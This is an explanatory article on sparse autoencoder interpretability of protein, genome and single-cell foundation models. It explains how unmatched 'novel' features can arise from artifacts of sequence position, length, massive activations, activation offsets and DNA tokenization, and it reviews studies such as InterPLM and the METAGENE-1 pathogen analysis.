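# Dataset and technical artifacts that look like new features in biological foundation models

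## Sparse autoencoder features and what it means for one to be unmatched

A biological foundation model is a large neural network trained without labels on many protein sequences, genomes or cells, then reused for other tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure. To find out what such a model has learned, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on its internal activity. The SAE rewrites that activity as a sum of a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers then compare each feature with biological databases. Many features match a known binding site, protein domain or pathway. Many others match nothing in the databases and are called unmatched. Some unmatched features may track biology that nobody has described. Others track the length of a sequence, the way software cut it into pieces, or the laboratory that measured a cell.

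### What the models read and predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue. ESM-2, a widely studied protein model, treats each residue as a token, the basic unit of a model's input. Training hides about 15% of the residues, and ESM-2 predicts them from the rest (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026, *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*). The penalty for each hidden residue is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true amino acid. This penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 3 when p is 0.05.

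Genome models learn from DNA sequences. Evo 2, for example, predicts each base from the bases before it. Single-cell models take as input the genes active in one cell. Geneformer receives these genes as a list ranked from most to least expressed, while scGPT receives gene names with measured expression values. Both learn by predicting hidden parts of their input.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, give a practical reason to look inside a model, which is that a researcher who knows which patterns drive a prediction can spot a spurious correlation. They also hope to find biology that people have missed. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, go further and hypothesize that predictive features with no known function play a role in unknown mechanisms. But Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025) reviewed the field in *Toward the Explainability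 of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* and found that researchers mostly used such methods to rediscover known patterns. They found no study that had derived a general rule of protein biology from a model.

### From activation to feature

At each layer, a model computes a list of numbers, called the activation x, for every token. In the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters, x has 320 numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because the model represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

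An SAE spreads x over a much longer list. Its encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero, which gives one strength for each dictionary entry:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Simon and Zou used 10,240 entries, 32 times the length of x. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Every feature i has a direction d_i in the model's activation space, and the decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its strength:

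$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the strengths to the loss, which pushes most strengths to zero. A TopK SAE enforces sparsity more directly by keeping the k largest strengths at each token and setting the rest to zero, so its loss needs only the reconstruction error. To build an atlas of Geneformer and scGPT features, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, kept 32 of 4,608 features at each Geneformer token. The reconstructions captured only 77% to 85% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer.

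Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and that choice changes what the features mean. According to Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, which describes the SAEs for the newer protein model ESMC, a small dictionary may hold one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Chance also affects which features an SAE learns. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, caution that two SAEs can learn different features from the same data. A feature therefore reflects one way of dividing up the model's activity, and another training run may divide it differently.

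### Matching a feature to an annotation

An annotation is a label that a database gives to a residue, a stretch of DNA or a gene. For proteins, many studies follow Simon and Zou's procedure in InterPLM, their SAE toolkit for ESM-2. They split 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot, the expert-curated part of the UniProt database, into validation and test halves. They rescaled each feature to a maximum strength of 1 and counted it as "on" at every residue where it exceeded a threshold, trying thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. They then compared the "on" residues with 433 Swiss-Prot labels.

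The comparison uses two numbers. Precision is the share of "on" residues that carry the label. Recall is the share of labeled domains in which the feature is on at least once. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose that a label covers 20 domains of 30 residues each. At threshold 0.5, a feature is on at 40 residues. Of these, 24 lie inside labeled domains and touch 18 of the 20. Precision is 24/40 = 0.6, recall is 18/20 = 0.9, and F1 is 0.72. At threshold 0.8, the feature is on at only 10 residues, all inside labeled domains but touching just 8 of them. Precision rises to 1, recall falls to 0.4, and F1 drops to 0.57. The procedure keeps the threshold with the higher F1, so the feature-label pair scores 0.72. A pair counts as a match if its F1 exceeds 0.5 in both halves of the data.

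Counting recall by domain rather than by residue makes a large difference. If recall were the share of labeled residues, it would be 24/600 = 0.04 in this example, F1 would be about 0.08, and the feature would go unmatched. Simon and Zou found a real example, a feature that fires on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of residues long. Its precision was perfect, and its recall was 0.011 by residue but 1.0 by domain.

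By this test, up to 2,548 features per layer matched a label, against at most 46 single neurons.

Researchers have applied the same scoring to DNA, using different labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compares features of HyenaDNA, a small genome model, with known binding sites for transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off) on human chromosome 14. That test has no label for a feature that marks the edge of a gene.

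Single-cell models need another method because their tokens are whole genes. Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which each feature was strongest and tested whether any pathway or gene set contained more of them than expected by chance. If a pathway contains 200 of 20,000 genes, 20 genes drawn at random will include 0.2 of its members on average, and fewer than one draw in 20,000 will include four or more. Fisher's exact test computes this probability, and a correction accounts for the many pathways tested. The labels came from the databases Gene Ontology, KEGG, Reactome, STRING and TRRUST. A feature can match a label by sharing only a handful of genes with it, and the test ignores everything the feature does outside its top 20.

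### How many features go unmatched

A feature is unmatched if it does not meet the threshold for agreement with any annotation researchers tested it against. The share of unmatched features depends heavily on the test.

| Study and model | Labels tested | Rule for a match | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou, ESM-2 8M, across layers | 433 Swiss-Prot labels | F1 above 0.5 in both halves | over 80% |
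| Setlur and colleagues, ESM-2 8M, layer 4 | InterPro labels on residues | better than shuffled data | 38.5% |
| Setlur and colleagues, ESM-2 8M, layer 4 | the same, plus whole-protein labels, position, sequence motifs and local geometry | better than shuffled data | 6.5% |
| Kendiukhov, Geneformer, 18 layers | five gene and pathway databases | enrichment of top 20 genes | 47.6% |
| Kendiukhov, scGPT, 12 layers | five gene and pathway databases | enrichment of top 20 genes | 69.0% |

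The three protein rows use the same model and dictionary size, although each team trained its own SAEs. The share of unmatched features falls from more than four in five to about one in fifteen, partly because the list of labels is longer and partly because the matching rule is easier to meet. Setlur and colleagues required only that a label predict a feature's activity better than it predicted shuffled activity, and most of their matches are weak. At layer 4, 82% of the features that local geometry "explained" scored below 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and the median for shuffled data is 0.007.

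Kendiukhov trained the Geneformer SAEs on a single leukemia cell line and the scGPT SAEs on immune, kidney and lung cells. The scGPT SAEs also had a dictionary less than half as large. The gap between 48% and 69% may reflect these choices as much as any difference between the two models.

Databases are also incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database, a standard catalog of short functional patterns in proteins, held only about 350 curated motifs as of 2025. A database can also lack a label for a known motif in a particular protein. Simon and Zou found a feature that fires on the Nudix box, a known enzyme motif. It fired strongly on one protein that had no Swiss-Prot label for the motif, although another database, InterPro, did list the motif for that protein.

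A written description of a feature does not count as a match. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that the language model GPT-5 has described all 16,384 features in ESMC's main dictionary, so if a description counted, no feature there would be unmatched.

### What "novel" has meant

Papers in this field use "novel" in several senses that are easy to confuse. Simon and Zou apply it to two things, neither of which is necessarily new to science: features that fit no existing annotation, and annotations that a feature suggests for a particular protein, such as a binding site that Swiss-Prot does not list.

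Kendiukhov's atlas uses "novel" in a sense further from the everyday one. A feature is novel if its direction has no cosine above 0.7 with any of the 50 main axes of variation in its layer, as found by singular value decomposition. On this definition 99.8% of Geneformer features are novel, yet 52.5% of the novel ones match a known pathway or gene set. The high figure follows largely from geometry. If features were at exact right angles to one another, no axis could have a cosine above 0.7 with more than two of them, so 50 axes could match at most 100 of a layer's 4,608 features. The real features are close to right angles, so the 99.8% is evidence about the geometry of the feature dictionary, not about undiscovered biology.

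### Why technical variables become features

A foundation model's training loss falls whenever its predictions improve, so training favors learning any regularity that helps prediction, whatever its source. If sequences from one group of species contain more of certain amino acids, a model that can recognize the group will predict hidden residues better. Hunklinger and Ferruz list several such regularities in public sequence data, including skewed composition, uneven sampling of species and differences between laboratory protocols.

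The SAE's loss also does not distinguish technical from biological signals. Suppose that a technical variable, where present, shifts the activation by a distance δ along a direction that no other feature covers. Without a feature for it, the shift adds δ² to the squared error. With a feature of strength f (and a direction of length 1), the error is (δ − f)² and the L1 penalty adds λf. The total is smallest at f = δ − λ/2, where the loss has fallen by (δ − λ/2)². Multiplying this by the share of tokens that show the shift gives the average reduction in loss per token. For a given λ, this reduction depends only on the shift's size and frequency, so a batch effect, meaning a systematic difference between laboratory runs, can get a dictionary entry more easily than a motif found in forty proteins.

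These features then go unmatched because biological databases have no entry for a sequencing run or for a token frame, the offset at which software starts cutting DNA into groups of bases. Researchers may also leave available information out of the test. Simon and Zou had each protein's length and organism, but they gave these fields only to the language model that wrote feature descriptions and did not score them with F1. They treated repeated regions and membrane-spanning segments the same way. A feature for membrane-spanning segments, which are well-established biology, could therefore go unmatched just as a feature for sequence length could. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for genome models, can help identify length features by regressing features on outside measurements that include sequence length.

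### Where artifacts come from

An artifact is a feature whose activity comes from how researchers collected or processed the data, fed it to the model, or extracted and scored the feature. The origin determines what would make the feature go away.

Data artifacts come from sampling, contamination and measurement. They include features for overrepresented species, stray DNA in a genome assembly and a laboratory's protocol. Cleaner or better balanced data should remove them.

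The input format creates artifacts even when the data are perfect. Models read tokens in numbered positions, often up to a maximum length, and some read DNA in groups of bases. Shifting the starting point or cutting the sequence elsewhere therefore changes the activations, although the molecule is the same.

Extraction and scoring can produce artifacts independent of the model's training. Simon and Zou shuffled the values inside ESM-2's weights, which destroys what the model has learned, and trained SAEs on the result. No feature matched a biological label, but hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid. The SAEs had recovered the identity of the input token, which is still present in the activations after shuffling. Scoring also adds errors. For example, the recombinase feature would fail if recall were counted residue by residue.

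A feature that matches a label can still be an artifact. If most proteins with a certain label come from bacteria, a feature that tracks bacterial composition will agree with the label. Composition is then a confound, a variable that makes the feature and the label agree because it is linked to both, even though they have no direct connection.

Some features that are usually suspected of being artifacts reflect real biology. Collagen has a glycine at every third residue, and Simon and Zou found three features that fire on this pattern. When they strengthened the features on one glycine, ESM-2 gave a higher probability to glycine three positions later, so the model uses the pattern. Biochemists have known about this repeat for decades. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-5's descriptions of ESMC's features assign 284 to repeats and 967 to biased composition. Such features can go unmatched simply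 because the labels don't include repeats.

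## Sequence position and length

Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, compares tokens by content, regardless of their order. ESM-2 and many other biological foundation models are transformers, so their developers have to supply position separately. Once the activations encode position, an SAE can learn features for it, and the same is true of length, which is the position of the last token.

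### How position and length enter the activations

A model can represent position by learning a vector for each position and adding it to the token's vector. It then has no vectors for positions beyond a fixed maximum length. *Long-context Protein Language Modeling Using Bidirectional Mamba with Shared Projection Layers* (2024) says that another protein model, ProtMamba, fails to extend beyond 2,048 tokens because it uses learned position vectors.

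ESM-2 and the genome model METAGENE-1 use rotary encoding instead. To decide how much the token at position m should draw on the token at position n, attention compares a query vector q with a key vector k. Rotary encoding first rotates q by an angle proportional to m and k by an angle proportional to n. Writing R for the rotation, the comparison becomes

$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q\cdot R_{n-m}\,k$$

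Only the distance n − m matters, so moving every token ten places along changes nothing.

Special tokens can reintroduce absolute position. ESM-2 places a start token before the first residue and an end token after the last. Suppose an attention head spreads its weight evenly over T tokens, and only the start token has a nonzero value v in some direction. The head then writes v/T at every token, which encodes length. In a model that reads from left to right, the token at position t can attend only to the first t tokens, so the same head writes v/t, which encodes position.

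A token's position is easy to extract from a language model's activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted linear regressions to middle-layer activations from eight language models. The regressions predicted the logarithm of the token's position with an R² above 0.91 in every model, where 1 is perfect prediction.

ESM-2 takes at most 1,022 residues, and both Adams and colleagues and Parsan and colleagues left longer proteins out of their SAE training data. As a result, residue 1 was always the first residue of a database entry. If developers instead crop long sequences into windows, the start token can precede any residue, and a feature for the start of a protein becomes one for the start of a window. Position is also tied to length in any dataset. Only long proteins have a residue 900, so a feature that fires there may reflect the families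 that long proteins belong to. In Geneformer's ranked gene lists, position is expression rank and length is the number of genes.

### Very large activations at a few tokens

The start token often also has a few extremely large activation values. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values that can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these values occur in two fixed dimensions, at the starting token and at the first period or line break. They barely change with the input, and they draw attention toward the tokens that carry them, an effect called an attention sink. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, large activations and attention sinks coincide largely because modern transformers normalize the input to each block. When the researchers removed that design choice, the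 two effects no longer coincided.

Massive activations are a problem for SAEs because they concentrate variance along one direction. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan tested, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single axis. A TopK SAE can reconstruct a large value on that axis in many ways. For example, it can reconstruct a value of 100 with one feature that points along the axis and has a strength of 100. It can also use two features that point 45 degrees to either side and have strengths of 71 each, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK limits how many features fire but not how strongly, so both solutions have the same loss. An L1 penalty favors the single feature because its strength is 100, while the two features' strengths add up to 142.

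The SAEs often used more features than necessary to represent the dominant axis. In SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 features active on tokens with massive activations pointed partly along that axis. Each model's dictionary contained 38 to 106 of these partial features, about 1% of the features that ever fired. When Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start, at most 2.6% of the partial features reappeared.

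These features are few but look important. Researchers often rank features by ablation, setting a feature to zero inside the model and measuring how the output changes. In five of the ten models, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features in that ranking had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. If a protein model behaves the same way, a researcher who looks for discoveries among the unmatched features with the largest effects will find fragments of a massive activation.

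An SAE can have a high overall reconstruction score and still miss much of the variance outside the dominant axis. If that axis holds a share w of the total variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant axis.

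Dropping the first position sometimes fixes the problem. This cut the dominant axis's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where other tokens also have massive activations. A more general remedy is to subtract the dominant axis before training the SAE and add it back afterward. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the kind Simon and Zou trained on ESM-2, had at least 95% recurrence without any remedy. Adams and colleagues used TopK SAEs, which are more susceptible to the problem.

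Delisle and Tan tested language models and one vision model, but no biological models. There are signs that protein models have massive activations too. *Long-context Protein Language Modeling Using Bidirectional Mamba with Shared Projection Layers* reports values above 400 in some layers of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, but no such values in a protein model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. A forum post, *Weird Features in Protein LLMs*, also reports that in many proteins, a few residues have ESM-C 300M activations unlike those at any other position, often with a very large magnitude. The post leaves open what those residues are. It also finds that activations within a long helix become less similar with distance, perhaps because each one includes a positional component. The post's observations are informal and cover only one model, and they do not establish that SAEs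 for protein models waste features as the language-model SAEs did.

### Offsets shared by every token

In a second kind of outlier, a few dimensions in some layers hold a large, nearly constant value for every token, whatever the input. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) tested 454 combinations of model and layer across language, vision, protein and genome models, including ESM3 and the structure predictor AlphaFold3.

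They measured the offset as γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, the size of the mean activation relative to the spread around it. Before training, an SAE's features point in random directions. If γ is large, a feature that points away from the mean receives a negative input on every token and never fires, which makes it a dead feature. A feature that points strongly along the mean fires on everything. For an SAE with a plain ReLU, the expected share of dead features at the start is

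$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 when researchers check 100,000 tokens. The share is close to zero at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3. The share is higher with TopK because features must also outcompete one another. With 64 active features out of 8,192, the corresponding formula gives 98% at γ = 15.

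Training revives some of these features, but slowly. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead features on GPT-2 after training, but 72% on AlphaFold3. On ESM3, 20% to 80% of features were dead, depending on the layer. Subtracting the mean activation beforehand cut the initial share of dead features from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to near zero on ESM3.

A dead feature cannot match an annotation, so counting dead features in the total overstates the unmatched share. A feature that fires on every token because of the offset looks as if it represents some property of the whole sequence. On ESM3, an SAE trained on centered activations recovered more biological concepts than an uncentered one with four times as many features.

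### Signal peptide, methionine or position 1

A feature that fires on the first residues of many proteins might mark a signal peptide, a short stretch at the start of a protein (the N-terminus) that routes the protein out of the cell. It might instead mark the initial methionine, the amino acid with which cells begin almost every protein, or position 1, whatever the residue there. The three nearly always occur together in ordinary data, so researchers have to edit the sequence to separate them.

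| Edit | Position feature | Initial-methionine feature | Signal-peptide feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 20 glycines and serines in front | moves to the first added residue | stops | stays with the peptide, from residue 21 |
| Replace the first methionine with alanine | stays | stops | stays |
| Delete the peptide but keep the methionine | stays | stays | stops |
| Copy the peptide into the middle of another protein | ignores the copy | ignores the copy | fires on the copy |

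The first and last edits have a weakness because real signal peptides sit at the N-terminus, and a model may have learned to recognize them only there. A feature that stops activating after a shift of 20 residues could still be a signal-peptide feature. The two middle edits are safer to interpret because they don't change the starting position. Shifting by one residue, then two, then five also helps. A feature for position 1 activates on a different residue after the first shift, while a signal-peptide feature should fade gradually, if at all.

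Deleting residues from the start of a protein changes its length as well as the positions of the remaining residues. As a control, researchers can trim the same number of residues from the other end, which shortens the protein without changing those positions. If this trimming changes a feature's activation near the start, the feature depends on length, distance from the end, or the missing residues. Tests that add residues need several different sequences, because a run of glycines and serines is itself a recognizable pattern. In genome models that read DNA in groups of bases, adding a single base also changes how the bases after it are grouped into tokens.

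Software pads short sequences with blank tokens so that it can process them alongside longer ones. If a protein's features change by more than rounding error when it shares a batch with a longer protein, the padding is affecting the computation. Padding tokens should also stay out of the SAE's training data, because they would be an easy pattern to learn.

Natural variation can sometimes replace editing. Signal peptides differ in length, so the cell cuts them off at different positions in different proteins. Adams and colleagues found one ESM-2 feature that fires at this cleavage site and two that fire across the peptide. If the first feature fires at the cleavage site whether the peptide is short or long, position alone cannot explain it.

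### Position features in the protein studies

Adams and colleagues also found a feature that had more to do with position than with disorder. They trained a classifier on SAE features to predict which residues are disordered, meaning they have no stable structure. In an early layer, the feature with the most weight for disorder fired on N-terminal residues. They call this a spurious correlation, since many proteins are disordered at the N-terminus. The feature would help a classifier on typical proteins but mislead it on a protein with a well-folded N-terminus.

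Annotation matching does not fully prevent this. A feature that fires on the first ten residues of every protein touches every signal peptide, so its recall by domain is 1. Its precision is roughly the share of test proteins that have a signal peptide. If that share exceeds one third, F1 exceeds 0.5 and the feature counts as a match, even though it does not respond to any property of the peptide. In a test set with fewer signal peptides, a feature for hydrophobic residues near the start could pass, since most signal peptides have a hydrophobic core. Parsan and colleagues matched features in the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 to all five of the targeting-peptide labels they tested. They did not report shift tests, so it is unclear how much of the signal behind these matches is positional.

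Neither study counted the features tied to position, termini or length. Adams and colleagues sorted features by activation pattern, but their categories describe how far a feature extends, not where it occurs. A feature for residues 1 to 15 and a feature for a 15-residue motif anywhere in a protein would both be classed as short motifs. Their "whole" category, for features active on more than 80% of a sequence, could contain family features, length features and features that are always on because of an offset. A first count would need no new labels, because the distance of each feature's strongest residues from either end of the protein is already in the data. Setlur and colleagues included position among their labels for the smallest ESM-2, so scoring features against position is practical.

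### How pooling creates length effects

Many labels apply to a whole sequence, such as a protein's location in the cell or the virus that a piece of DNA came from. To compare a feature with such a label, researchers pool the feature's activations across all tokens into one number, and most pooling methods make that number depend on sequence length.

Averaging over tokens turns a position feature into a length feature. If a feature has strength 1 on the first 20 residues and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.1 in a protein of 200 residues and 0.02 in one of 1,000. Adams and colleagues averaged features in this way to predict whether hamster ovary cells, a standard production system, would express a human protein. The two features that best predicted expression activate on long motifs specific to a terminus. Either the biology of the terminus or protein length could explain this. Adams and colleagues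 do not report how well length alone predicts expression.

Asking whether a feature fires anywhere in the sequence has a stronger length effect. If it fires on each token with probability p, independently of the other tokens, it fires at least once in T tokens with probability

$$P(\text{active}) = 1-(1-p)^T$$

In an SAE with 32,768 features, 64 of which fire on each token, the average feature has p = 64/32,768, or 1 in 512. It is active in 5.7% of sequences with 30 tokens and 11.1% of sequences with 60. Among 10,000 sequences of each length, about 570 of the short ones and 1,110 of the long ones activate the feature, a difference of nearly 14 standard errors. The feature will therefore test as significantly enriched in the longer class even though it has no connection to the label. The same holds for almost every other feature in the dictionary.

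Much smaller differences in length are enough to produce a detectable difference in how often features are active. When sequences have 42 tokens in one class and 49 in the other, the average feature is active in 7.9% of the shorter sequences and 9.1% of the longer ones, a difference of about three standard errors.

### The METAGENE-1 study

These numbers match the design of a study from an April 2026 hackathon. METAGENE-1 is a 7-billion-parameter model of metagenomic reads, the short stretches of sequence from mixed samples such as wastewater. In *Sparse Autoencoder Interpretability of the METAGENE-1 Genomic Foundation Model*, Jain, Jackson and colleagues ran 20,000 reads through the model, half labeled as pathogen and half as non-pathogen. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features and 64 active per token, averaged each feature over the read, and tested whether it was active more often in one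 class. A feature's average is above zero whenever it fires at least once in the read, so this is the "fires anywhere" test.

At the last of the model's 32 layers, 16,519 features were enriched in pathogen reads and 2,534 in non-pathogen reads. It is unlikely that half the dictionary represents something about pathogens. If the pathogen reads were longer, that alone would produce this imbalance. Reads range from about 100 to 291 bases, so the two classes could differ in length, but the study does not report lengths by class, and this explanation remains untested. The relevant measure of length is the token count, which can differ between two reads with the same number of bases.

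One of the study's own results suggests that length is only part of the explanation. The formula treats the tokens in a read as independent and predicts about 1,870 active features for a read of only 30 tokens, but the average read activated 892, or 2.7% of the dictionary. Neighboring tokens evidently share many features, which weakens the effect of length but does not remove it. A feature active in 2.2% of one class and 3.2% of the other would still differ by more than four standard errors.

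The second result is harder to explain by length. Jain and colleagues repeated the analysis at earlier layers, with the same reads and SAE settings. Layer 8 had 6,566 pathogen-enriched features and 6,476 non-pathogen-enriched ones, and layer 16 had 5,855 and 5,740. A large difference in length should skew the counts in the same direction at every layer. It could have little effect at the earlier layers only if the same features tended to stay active along a read, so that extra tokens added few new ones. Alternatively, the tokens within a pathogen read may share fewer features with one another at layer 32, in which case pathogen reads would activate more of the dictionary than non-pathogen reads of equal length.

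The study's strongest evidence that the features reflect biology comes from BLAST, a program that searches databases for similar sequences. Jain and colleagues picked 50 pathogen-associated features at layer 32 and ran BLAST on the ten pathogen reads that activated each feature most strongly. For 12 features, at least seven of the ten reads matched a single virus (human astrovirus for nine features, noroviruses for three). Average identity was at least 97.7%, and none of the 12 fired on non-pathogen reads at the threshold used. Layer 16 yielded 30 such features.

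Length is a poor explanation for these detectors, because a feature that responded to long reads would be unlikely to favor one virus and skip all 10,000 non-pathogen reads. But the study does not report how common each virus was among the pathogen reads, which is needed to judge whether seven astrovirus reads out of ten is surprising. If astrovirus supplied 30% of the pathogen reads, a feature with no preference among viruses would reach at least seven about 1% of the time. At 60%, it would do so 38% of the time. BLAST also identifies the whole read, not the part that activates the feature, so a detector might respond to a viral gene or to the virus's overall base composition. The search covered only 50 of the 16,519 enriched features, and these were chosen as promising candidates, so they are a poor guide to the rest.

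Jain and colleagues also tested the result on a second sequencing delivery of 20,000 reads. A classifier trained on the first delivery was 94.0% accurate on the second and 94.8% accurate on its training reads. The features' enrichment scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 between deliveries, and 10,510 features were significant in both. Jain and colleagues report that this overlap is 83.5% of the first delivery's significant features, which implies about 12,600 such features instead of 16,519. The two counts are probably based on different criteria.

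Transfer to the second delivery makes chance an unlikely explanation and rules out quirks of the first, but it cannot rule out anything the two deliveries share. Both came from a similar source, carry the same kind of labels and cover the same range of lengths. If the process that produced the pathogen reads made them longer, it probably did so both times, and a length effect would transfer just as well as a biological one.

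Researchers could easily determine whether length produced the imbalance at layer 32 by cutting every read to the same number of tokens, averaging the features again and repeating the enrichment test. If length is the cause, the ratio of 6.5 to 1 should fall toward the even split at layers 8 and 16. The 12 virus detectors should largely still work, except in reads where truncation removes the sequence they respond to.

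## Tokenization

DNA has no spaces or punctuation, so the developers of a genome model have to decide where each token ends. Most protein models avoid this problem by treating each amino acid as a token. METAGENE-1's tokens vary in length, so reads cut to the same number of tokens would still have different numbers of bases. In genome models, an SAE can learn features for how software split the sequence into tokens as well as for the sequence itself.

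### Ways of cutting DNA

HyenaDNA and Evo 2 use one token per base. *DNATokenizer* (2026), a paper on fast DNA tokenization, notes that this scheme has no token boundaries that could cut through a motif. Its drawback is that inputs are longer than with multi-base tokens, so they take more compute to process.

The Nucleotide Transformer shortens its input about sixfold by splitting it into non-overlapping 6-mers, or runs of six bases. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible 6-mers. According to *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026), the model's second version has a vocabulary of 4,107 tokens. These include single bases, used for positions left over when a sequence's length is not a multiple of six or an unknown base interrupts it.

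An earlier model, DNABERT, used overlapping k-mers, with a new token starting at every base. Neighboring tokens then share all but one of their bases, which makes hidden tokens easy to guess. *DNABERT-2* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2023) replaced this scheme with byte-pair encoding, which METAGENE-1 also uses. *HGDNA* (2026) uses overlapping tokens again and predicts 6-mers from left to right. Five of the six bases in each new token are already known, so only four tokens are possible.

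Byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary from data. It starts with the four bases and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. On the string TATACGTATAGC, the first two merges go as follows:

| Step | Tokens | Most frequent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Start | T A T A C G T A T A G C | T + A, four times |
| After merge 1 | TA TA C G TA TA G C | TA + TA, twice |
| After merge 2 | TATA C G TATA G C | none occurs more than once |

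On real genomes, merging continues until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Zhou and colleagues trained models with three vocabulary sizes and settled on 4,096 tokens, which shortened sequences about fivefold.

The software then applies the same merges, in the same order, to new sequences, so where it cuts a motif depends on the bases around it. For example, TATAC and GATAC both contain the motif ATAC, but the two merges above split TATAC into TATA and C, and GATAC into G, A, TA and C.

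### Shifting the 6-mer frame

With non-overlapping 6-mers, the token boundaries depend on where the sequence starts. The 25-base sequence below contains AGATAA, a binding site for the GATA family of transcription factors. Each row starts one base later than the row above.

| Bases dropped | Tokens | Pieces of AGATAA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CCGTAC AGATAA GGCTTC ACTGCA G | AGATAA |
| 1 | CGTACA GATAAG GCTTCA CTGCAG | A, GATAA |
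| 2 | GTACAG ATAAGG CTTCAC T G C A G | AG, ATAA |
| 3 | TACAGA TAAGGC TTCACT G C A G | AGA, TAA |
| 4 | ACAGAT AAGGCT TCACTG C A G | AGAT, AA |
| 5 | CAGATA AGGCTT CACTGC A G | AGATA, A |

No 6-mer appears in more than one row, although a GATA protein would bind the same site in all six. The model receives each token as an arbitrary number, so it has to learn from data that AGATAA and GATAAG are nearly the same sequence.

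With 6-mer tokens, a motif of m bases, where m is at most 6, fits inside one token in 7 − m of the six frames. AGATAA fits in one frame, and its four-base core, GATA, fits in three. Longer motifs never fit. Byte-pair encoding also splits motifs, even though it can form longer tokens. *DNACHUNKER* (2026) counted the tokens covering each occurrence of 29 transcription-factor motifs and three types of regulatory element. The average was 2.47 with byte-pair encoding, 2.32 with 6-mers and 1.22 with a tokenizer that learned where to cut.

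In protein-coding DNA, the effects of the token frame can also be hard to separate from biology. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three bases, called codons. Six is a multiple of three, so within an uninterrupted coding stretch every 6-mer token starts at the same position in a codon. A feature for tokens that start on a codon boundary would therefore depend on both the gene's reading frame and where the software starts tokenizing. Dropping one base from the start of the sequence would turn the feature off across the whole stretch.

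### Testing all six offsets and the opposite strand

To test whether a feature tracks a site or a token, researchers can drop zero to five bases from the start of the sequence and run the model and SAE on each of the six versions. They assign each token's feature strength to the bases it covers, then line up the results by genome position. A feature for the GATA site should be active on the same bases in all six runs, whereas a feature for the token AGATAA should be active there in only one.

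Shifting the sequence by one base does not rule out position features. A feature for the tenth token still fires on the tenth token after the shift, so it seems to stay at the same place in the sequence. Dropping exactly six bases from the start is a useful control because it keeps the remaining 6-mers the same and moves them all earlier by one token.

A feature that fails the test may still be part of a biological signal. The model might detect the site in every frame while the SAE represents it with six separate features, one per frame. Researchers should check whether other features activate on the same bases when the frame shifts. If they do, the group tracks the site even though no single feature does so reliably.

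Byte-pair encoding has no fixed set of six offsets, so researchers can instead vary a motif's tokens by changing the bases around it. They can also leave the DNA unchanged and split the motif into shorter tokens, since the vocabulary includes every single base. However, the unusual tokenization may itself affect the model.

A second test, which also works for single-base models, uses the opposite DNA strand. The sequence on one strand determines the sequence on the other, called its reverse complement. To obtain it, researchers reverse the order of the bases and swap A with T and C with G, so AGATAA becomes TTATCT. Base i of a sequence of length L moves to position L + 1 − i.

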